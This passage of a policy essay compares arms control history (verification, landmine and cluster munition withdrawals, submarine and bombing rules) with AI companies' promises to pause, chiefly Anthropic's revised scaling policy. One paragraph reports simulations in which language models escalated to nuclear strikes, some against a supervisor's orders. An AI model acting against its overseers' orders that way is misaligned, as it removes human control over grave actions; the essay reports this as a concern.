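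A larger prize makes restraint harder but never impossible. Even if the payoff from cheating is 21, governments with a δ of 0.9 can still hold back, provided that they notice cheating at once. Restraint is also harder when the payoff from an open race is higher. If that payoff is 2.5 instead of 1, and the payoff from cheating is again 5, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because going back to the race is no longer much of a punishment. If the race and restraint have the same payoff, the threat of a race deters nobody.

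Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves a general version in which each breach may go unnoticed. With the original payoffs and a 50 percent chance of detection per round, δ must be at least two thirds. Dasdan also proves that if an open race is the worst that the other side can inflict, no other publicly known arrangement sustains full restraint better. The proof assumes no false alarms, which real governments cannot count on. Governments also cannot measure each other's δ, which may be very low for a leader who expects to lose power or go to war soon.

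### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments seldom sign agreements to limit weapons, even though good monitoring can make restraint worthwhile. In their model, one state might build a weapon and another wants to check that it has not. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build weapons of its own, than keep the agreement. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

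In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a breach would leave both states in the same military position as if they had no agreement, so neither would lose anything by trying one. On this account, which challenges the obsolescence thesis, states fail to limit valuable weapons because they cannot check on each other safely, not simply because the weapons are valuable.

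The treaties between the world wars fit this account. Battleships were among the most prized weapons of their day, and the great powers limited them in the Washington and London naval treaties. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Governments could not agree to limit armies and air forces. Factories for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have tracked this. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown France, which was relying on a British promise of protection, how few military supplies Britain had.

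Satellites later made it possible to monitor missiles, as spies had monitored battleships. Coe and Vaynman argue that American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the similar SALT I talks because each side could by then count the other's missile silos from space. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty moved on trucks, so satellites could not keep track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept such inspections at their own weapons plants either.

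The second round succeeded with narrower inspections. Inspectors visited declared sites at short notice, watched the destruction of missiles, and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. A sensor at the Soviet factory could show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another device, which measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical to it from the outside.

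The comparison between the two rounds is good evidence because the weapon stayed the same while the inspections changed, but they were not the only change. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between, and Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Gorbachev may also have wanted the missiles less than his predecessors did.

Iraq shows how an agreement can fail even when the weapons are gone. It had suspended its programs for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To be convincing, inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security, at a time when the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American officials concluded that it was hiding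 weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

### Reciprocity in war

Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* examines 48 wars to test whether restraint survives once the fighting has started. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan, and rated how well each side followed the laws of war in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. He reports that compliance and reciprocity were stronger when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was worse where individual soldiers had more opportunity to break the rules, and violations tended to come early in a war.

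According to Lamberth and Scharre, Morrow found that treaties helped mainly by letting enemies coordinate on what to refrain from. In democracies, domestic institutions made governments somewhat more likely to keep complying after the enemy had stopped. Morrow also argued that when the first violation comes late in a war, the winning side is more likely to commit it. One explanation from the repeated game is that an army about to win has few rounds left in which the enemy can punish it.

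The correlation between the two sides' violations doesn't prove that fear of retaliation restrained them beforehand. Some wars are more savage than others, and both armies may break the rules for the same reasons. The finding about ratification gives the retaliation explanation a little support, since savagery alone would not explain why reciprocity is stronger between enemies who have ratified the same treaty. But governments that ratify may also be the ones most inclined to comply.

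Retaliation can destroy restraint as well as protect it. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. The repeated-game model leaves out accidents that look like deliberate attacks.

Lamberth and Scharre separate whether a limit is feasible from whether states want one. To judge feasibility, they ask whether the rule is clear, whether governments can control their own forces well enough to obey it, whether others can verify compliance, and how many countries must take part. A complete ban is easier to keep in wartime than a rule with exceptions, because any use is a violation, whatever the circumstances. Rules that allowed submarines or bombers to attack some targets but not others mostly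 collapsed. The American and Soviet missile treaties had very complicated rules, but they involved only two countries and limited what each could build in peacetime, when there was time to resolve disputes.

Adding countries makes each of these problems worse. Two rivals can punish each other directly by resuming the arms race. With five, punishing one violator threatens the other three as well, and each country may hope that another will do it. In Perkovich's example, a deal between India and Pakistan would turn into a negotiation among at least five powers, because India would want limits on China and China would point to the United States. The United States also wants forces large enough to deter Russia and China together, which neither country is likely to accept.

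### Would the same conditions work for AI?

Fujimoto and Benz argue that governments should draw on nuclear arms control to limit military AI, because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers developing ways to check on each other. They are less confident that its methods will work for AI. A neutron detector measures a physical quantity that both sides' experts can confirm, but no comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do. They compare military AI with biology, where private companies, widespread expertise and peaceful uses of the same research have for decades kept governments from agreeing on inspections.

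They also doubt that governments could always keep their promises. In simulated crises, language models from 2024 and 2025 sometimes escalated to nuclear strikes, and some did so against a supervisor's orders. A government that relied on such a model might break an agreement it had meant to keep. These simulations are weak evidence about current models, but Lamberth and Scharre's condition that states must be able to control their own forces would apply to AI systems as much as to soldiers.

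Dasdan is more pessimistic. He compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judges it harder to control on most of them. The scores are his own judgments, but his main reason is persuasive. Missile defenses earn nothing in peacetime, while the AI that helps an army also helps the economy, and no clear line separates the military and economic uses. In the repeated game, this raises the payoff from an open race. If that payoff is almost as high as the payoff from restraint, threatening to resume the race deters very little. The missile treaties succeeded largely because both governments saw the race as a waste of money.

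The opposite argument is that an AI race could be far worse for everyone than the arms race was. Dasdan cites Katzke and Futerman, who argued in 2024 that a race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the others will hold back. If the winner might lose control of what it had built, the payoff for cheating could fall from 5 to below 3. Restraint would then require only confidence in the other side, not patience. Dasdan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham and colleagues in which the race resembles the game above for some payoffs and a trust dilemma for others. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the governments and companies involved believe the technology to be, and Dasdan concedes that they may discount the danger or trust themselves to control it.

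Trachtenberg's doubts about Russia and China would apply to AI too. But the Soviet Union was also hostile, and Johnson's letter appealed only to the cost and futility of a race.

How many parties an agreement needs depends on what it would limit. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, estimated that the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build AI models. A limit on training the largest models might therefore need only a few signatories, as the missile treaties did, but almost everyone would have to sign a limit on how people use models that anyone can download. Companies built 51 of the notable models of 2023 and governments built two, so a treaty would also have to bind firms that have their own reasons to compete.

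Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting behavior instead of technology. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous maneuvers without limiting the ships themselves. Lamberth and Scharre agree that this could work for systems like unmanned warships, whose movements other navies can see. It would not work for AI used inside a nuclear command system, which no outsider can observe. Software inspections could also fail, because a government could install a different version after the inspectors leave.

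Coe and Vaynman's problem may also be more severe for AI than it was for missiles. An inspector with full access to an AI model could leave with a working copy, while one who learned the design of a Soviet missile still had to build it. Any inspections would have to reveal as little as the sensor at the missile factory did, and researchers are still working out how to do that for software.

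## What happens when a banned weapon becomes useful

The INF Treaty failed after the missiles it banned had become more valuable. Several other restrictions also covered weapons that later became more valuable, and these cases are the most direct test of whether restrictions fail when the banned weapon becomes more useful.

| Restriction | What made the capability more valuable | What governments did |
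|---|---|---|
| Ban on dropping explosives from balloons, 1899 | Airships and airplanes | Most of the major powers did not ratify the renewal of 1907 |
| Duty of submarines to warn merchant ships, before 1914 and again from 1930 | Armed merchant ships, and wars in which imports were decisive | Germany gave up the rule in 1917, and both sides ignored it in the Second World War |
| British and German restraint on bombing cities, 1939 to 1940 | Possibly the fall of France | Both began bombing cities after a stray raid in August 1940 |
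| Ban on anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Russia's war in Ukraine | Five countries near Russia left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Ban on cluster munitions, 2008 | The same war | Lithuania left in 2025 |
| New START limits on nuclear weapons, 2010 | Russian and Chinese buildups | The treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Nothing obvious | The ban remains in force |

### Balloons, submarines and city bombing

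The delegates of 1899 limited the balloon ban to five years because they expected someone to build a more accurate, steerable balloon soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy were ahead in aviation and opposed an extension. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban, when one of its leading generals hoped that bombing from balloons would make up for a small army. In 1907 it supported renewal because aircraft now threatened its naval advantage. A government may therefore favor a ban because a weapon is becoming useful, if it expects its rivals to benefit most.

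An Italian airman dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in November 1911, and by 1918 every major power in the war had bombed enemy cities. The 1907 conference had agreed on a narrower rule against bombarding undefended towns. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the delegates did not foresee how weak air defenses would be. A city with a few guns counted as defended, even though the guns could do little to stop a raid.

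The submarine rule failed for a similar reason. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface, give a warning and take the crew aboard. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Complying also meant giving up concealment, which was most of what made a submarine useful. In February 1917 Germany abandoned the rule altogether, hoping to starve Britain into surrender.

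Governments agreed to much the same rule again after the war. Christopher Ford (2021), a former senior American arms control official, describes the 1922 and 1930 limits on using submarines against merchant ships in his speech *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*. Germany broke the limits in the Second World War, and the US Navy ordered its submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In peacetime the rule had barely constrained these governments, since none of them was trying to cut off an enemy's imports.

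City bombing fits the dynamic version less well. In August 1940, German crews lost their way and bombed London by accident. Lamberth and Scharre think Hitler had held back until then for fear of retaliation, and once Britain had bombed Berlin in response, there was no British restraint left to preserve. In the inequality, *R* had fallen, but bombing London was no more valuable than before, so *V* had not changed. A defender of the dynamic version could reply that *V* had already risen in June, when France fell. German bombers could then fly from airfields across the Channel, and Britain had few ways of attacking Germany except from the air. Restraint may therefore have been fragile before the accident.

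### The landmine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, whether that person is a soldier or a child. In the 1990s governments tried to restrict these mines through United Nations talks that required every state to agree, so the states that relied on mines could block a ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty outside those talks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines under any circumstances.

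The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of the mine ban treaty. For Devereaux, whose thesis is about great powers, this is decisive, because the states that mattered most never gave up the weapon. But the treaty changed what many other armies owned. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which totaled more than 55 million mines.

The ban also seems to have influenced the United States, which stayed out of the treaty because it thought it might need mines in a Korean war, where they seemed most useful. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States made no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. This restraint weakened as well. President Joe Biden's administration sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that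 would let American commanders use some types anywhere in the world.

In March 2025 the defense ministers of four of Russia's neighbors, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, recommended withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. The *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) cites the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus and calls for "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the border. Finland followed in April. The three Baltic states filed formal notice on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, ending with Poland's on February 20, 2026.

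Russia had never joined the treaty, so these countries gave up no Russian restraint by leaving it. Poland told the other members in 2025 that disarmament "cannot be one-sided", but it had already been one-sided when Poland signed the treaty in 1997 and when it finally ratified it in 2012, the year Finland joined. By 2025, however, a land war seemed more likely, which made mines more valuable.

Countries faced little penalty for leaving the convention. Its members expressed "regret" at their annual meeting. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, thought this too weak. Voters did not seem to mind much either. The lower house of Poland's parliament approved withdrawal by 413 votes to 15, as Bereziuk reports in *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*.

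These governments' production plans suggest that they now value mines more. Inferring this from the withdrawals alone would be circular. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland intend to make new mines, and according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026), Poland and Finland plan to make millions. Some of this may be meant to impress Russia, but deterring an invasion is one of the reasons they value mines.

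The treaty's exit clause probably affected the timing. The notice that the United Nations circulated as *Finland* (2025) quotes the clause, under which a country at war when its six-month notice period ends remains a member until the war is over. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave before one starts. In the *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, the president conceded that Finland faced no immediate military threat but pointed to its long border with Russia.

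Ukraine was already at war, so it could no longer leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and the other members rejected the move. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the campaigners' annual survey, says the survey found Ukraine using mines. The clause that keeps members from leaving in wartime may therefore have led some to leave while they were at peace, without stopping a member at war from using mines.

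### The members that stayed

The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, and 161 of them, or 97 percent, stayed. Lebanon has since joined, which makes 162.

Most of these countries have given up very little. The Marshall Islands, which joined in 2025, has no army. The eight members that had a land border with Russia before 2025 are a better test. One of them, Belarus, is Russia's ally. Of the other seven, which might have to fight Russia on land, six have tried to get out of the ban. Five left the treaty, and Ukraine says it has suspended it. The exception is Norway, whose border with Russia is about 200 kilometers of Arctic terrain, compared with more than 1,300 kilometers for Finland.

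Nobody seems to have counted how many of the remaining members face a likely land war elsewhere, and any count depends on what one considers likely. Besides Norway and Ukraine, a short list would include Lebanon, Thailand, Cambodia, Ethiopia, Eritrea, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Adding doubtful cases might bring the total to about 20 of the 162.

These countries have stayed, which the dynamic version does not obviously predict, although some may be breaking the ban. Thailand and Cambodia fought each other in 2025, and the Associated Press reports evidence of newly laid mines along their border, though who laid them is unconfirmed. Lebanon is the most surprising case because it joined after Israel, a non-member, invaded it in 2024. But the Lebanese army has mostly stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, so it may have little use for mines.

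### Cluster munitions and New START

A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters many smaller explosives, some of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. Lamberth and Scharre think the success of the landmine campaign probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible. Lithuania left that ban in early 2025, which Amnesty International (2025) mentioned when it criticized Finland's plan to leave the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the cluster munitions ban, so Lithuania was the only one of the five that could leave. The convention continues, and Fruet notes in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) that states met in Laos to discuss it in the autumn of 2026.

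New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without either side withdrawing. Russia and the United States would have had to negotiate a new agreement to keep the limits, whereas a member of the landmine treaty stays bound unless it acts to leave. New START's expiry is therefore weaker evidence of increased demand for nuclear weapons than a withdrawal would be.

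There were still signs of increased demand. Ford observed in 2021 that Russia was building long-range nuclear systems that no agreement covered, while China was rapidly expanding its arsenal. He also describes how the United States and Britain failed to agree on cruiser limits in 1927, partly because each wanted ships in case of trouble with Japan. A rival outside an agreement makes the weapon more valuable to the members without increasing the penalty for breaking the limit. Russia posed the same problem for the landmine treaty.

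### Blinding lasers and expanding bullets

Sweden and Switzerland began campaigning against blinding lasers in 1986, and governments banned them in 1995. Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that the ban had been successful so far. There had been some demand for the weapons. The United States canceled its research program shortly before the negotiations, and in early 1995 sellers were advertising two types of laser that could have been used against people's eyes.

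There is little sign that demand for blinding lasers has grown since they were banned. Armies are still allowed to use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle an enemy temporarily or burn through a drone, and a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them instead. These alternatives have improved, so blinding lasers probably offer less advantage over them than before. The ban has lasted for three decades, but it has not faced the pressure that the landmine ban faced after 2022, so nobody knows whether it would hold.

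The 1899 ban on bullets that expand inside the body met more resistance. Britain was already making such bullets, and its delegate argued that ordinary ones did not stop a determined enemy in colonial wars. Britain accepted the ban in 1907, over the objections of some of its officers, because using the bullets was damaging its reputation. Police forces now use expanding bullets widely, since they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander. The bullets are evidently useful, yet the ban on using them in war survives. This is only modest evidence against the strong version of the thesis, because an ordinary rifle bullet will usually put a soldier out of action too.

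The Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit may soon face a harder test. Few governments had much reason to put them there when the treaty was signed in 1967, but armies now depend on satellites. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon that could destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied.

### Bans made in advance

Governments banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit before any army relied on them, so no country had to replace them in its defense plans. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that bans can be easier to agree on at that stage, and they also cite the bans on nuclear weapons on the seabed and on military bases in Antarctica.

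Governments may also be reluctant to ban a weapon when they don't yet know how useful it will be. Before a weapon has been used, campaigners also have no victims to point to. In 1899 the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected to banning gas shells, arguing that nobody could yet show they were cruel. The campaign against blinding lasers addressed this problem by comparing the lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918.

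The greater risk is that the ban will cover the wrong thing. The 1899 gas declaration applied only to projectiles. When Germany first used chlorine on a large scale, at Ypres in 1915, its troops released the gas from canisters and so technically complied. To avoid this mistake, the negotiators of the laser ban based it on what a weapon is designed to do. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever their power or range, so it does not become outdated when lasers improve. But it allows lasers that blind people by accident, an exception the United States wanted. Outsiders may also find it hard to prove what a designer intended.

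Lamberth and Scharre see the same choice ahead for military AI, and they compare a rule against all of it to a 19th-century ban on industrialization. The treaties between 1868 and 1936 limited particular weapons, or how armies could use them, and none tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Governments would likewise have to decide which uses of AI to forbid, before they know which ones will matter most.

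Efforts to restrict a weapon can continue after a flawed first rule. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets left out expanding ones, but other governments later used its wording to argue that Britain should give those up too. Rules for bombing took much longer, and governments did not formally agree on a full set for attacking targets on land from the air until 1977, 78 years after the balloon ban.

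## Do AI companies keep promises to stop?

Governments that banned weapons in advance had to guess which ones would matter. AI companies faced the same difficulty in 2023, when some began promising to stop training or releasing models that became too dangerous. Few other forms of self-restraint could cost a company as much. If the obsolescence thesis is right, these promises should last only until a company would have to stop.

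### If-then commitments

Companies make these promises in safety frameworks, published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the policy's third version, the original was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

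Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards were not ready in time. If tests showed that a model was about to reach the biological weapons threshold, and Anthropic could not yet reliably block dangerous answers, it would pause until it could. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund quote the company's old description of the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

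A promise to stop if safeguards fall behind capabilities is easy to keep while safeguards keep up. It becomes harder to keep once models are very capable, which is also when customers want them most. The promise is therefore a good test of whether restrictions on AI give way as demand for a capability grows.

The policy always had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also have to press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle. Many people still thought the pause was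 binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

### The safeguards that came due

Anthropic did keep the first expensive commitment in the policy. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models, including classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It later judged that it had done this alone and at a reasonable cost.

It also adjusted some requirements. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes a revision of May 14, 2025, that narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month the company activated it. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. After the revision, it did not cover any sophisticated insiders. In 2024, Anthropic had reported finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests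 to six months. The company called the security change minor and argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed tests. Both explanations are plausible, but in both cases Anthropic was free to rewrite a requirement it had to meet.

### Version 3.0

By early 2026, Anthropic was close to facing a harder requirement. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, the policy then in force required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk that such a model would pursue goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, did not include the threshold.

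| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable | No commitment |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Anthropic's own commitment, subject to the escape clause | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated research | A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | A model that can "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" |
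| What Anthropic must do at that threshold | Make an affirmative case that it has reduced the risks | Pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap, which are not binding |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | The same, plus a Risk Report on its models every three to six months |

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. It argues that if it paused while the others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". No rival had promised to stop if Anthropic did, so Anthropic had no restraint by others to lose, and *R* in the inequality was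 zero.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

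The argument about less careful rivals is hard to assess because it is both plausible and convenient. It would justify carrying on as long as even one serious competitor was less careful, and there will probably always be one. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not pay for billion-dollar training runs if safety commitments got in the way of returns.

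Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They later came to see it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. They also value the new Risk Reports for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

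Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If well-informed observers never expected the company to keep its promise, the promise probably restrained it less than its wording suggested. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

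Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, effective July 8, as the current version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, includes another update to the threshold for automated research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

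OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework began with much the same idea as Anthropic's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of early frameworks, found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's safeguards were not good enough.

OpenAI later added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). This works differently from the reciprocity that helped to restrain armies. An army that threatened to use gas if its enemy did gave the enemy a reason to hold back. A company that threatens to weaken its safeguards gives its rivals little reason to keep theirs, because doing so would hardly harm them, except by making it a stronger competitor for their customers. The clause therefore gives OpenAI a way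 out of its promise without doing much to deter rivals. If several companies had similar clauses, the first to release a poorly protected model could free the others from their promises.

A framework also needs someone with the power to stop a project. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly review of company safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The review also found that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At both companies, the leaders, who are under the most commercial pressure, seem able to decide whether the promise to stop applies.

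There is one report of a framework interrupting OpenAI's work. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, writes that the company paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, in August 2026, after researchers rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the framework. The article comes from a minor news site, so it is weak evidence.

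### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The announcement appeared in an amended prospectus filed with the US securities regulator, where Anthropic had to describe its safety policy because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this version with an earlier amended one, in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

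METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, used private company data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought these models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. When the evidence is this ambiguous, a company that judges itself has some choice about when to declare that it has met a threshold.

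Declaring that it expected its research to double in speed did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.0, it only had to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Before February 2026, the same finding would have required it to pause, invoke the escape clause, or put in place safeguards that it thought might be out of reach. Anthropic had removed that requirement less than nine months before it would have applied.

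The company nevertheless delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

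The six-week delay is some evidence against the strong version of the thesis, because a leading company gave up time on a capability it wanted when no rule required it to. But six weeks is a small sacrifice. If a company's research runs at twice its old speed, it would still make 92 weeks of progress at the old speed in the other 46 weeks of the year. This assumes that all progress stops during the delay, which overstates the loss.

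Amodei has also made clear that he does not intend to stop. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would limit how fast companies can let AI improve itself, which goes some way toward the campaign for regulation that Williams and Freund wanted.

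One promise to stop remains. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Unlike the 2023 policy, this promise has no test or threshold, so it depends entirely on what the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

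Amodei explains why a company might restrain itself by pointing to reputation, the *M* in the inequality. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it may explain the spread of practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a framework. Reputation did not preserve the promise to pause, which no rival has copied in a stronger form.

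### Counting kept promises

AI companies made commitments to the White House in 2023. *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarizes an August 2025 study that scored how well 16 companies had complied, and the average was 53 percent. The seven companies that signed first, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6 percent.

None of these commitments required a company to stop anything, yet companies fell well short on the most demanding ones. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Secrecy may explain some of these low scores, because a company with good security has reason not to describe it. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, because companies averaged only 34.4 percent on letting outsiders report flaws in a model, which is fairly cheap.

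In a review published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, seven outside experts reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Their evidence, all from before June 3, was mostly public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered.

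Elon Musk's xAI was the only other company in the review that had published a framework, and the reviewers found nothing in that framework linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. So four of the five companies with frameworks had retreated from a promise to pause. The review found no published framework at the four remaining companies, so they had no such promise to weaken.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, which are matters of judgment. It matters less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, and Anthropic acknowledges its change.

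The same companies now say they would accept mutual restraint. Shortly before the review came out, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each proposal would require several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms others could verify. No company offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. These positions are consistent with Anthropic's claim that it abandoned the promise because it would have been stopping alone, but they are also what a company would say if it did not want to stop and expected its conditions never to be met.

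### Cheap promises and expensive ones

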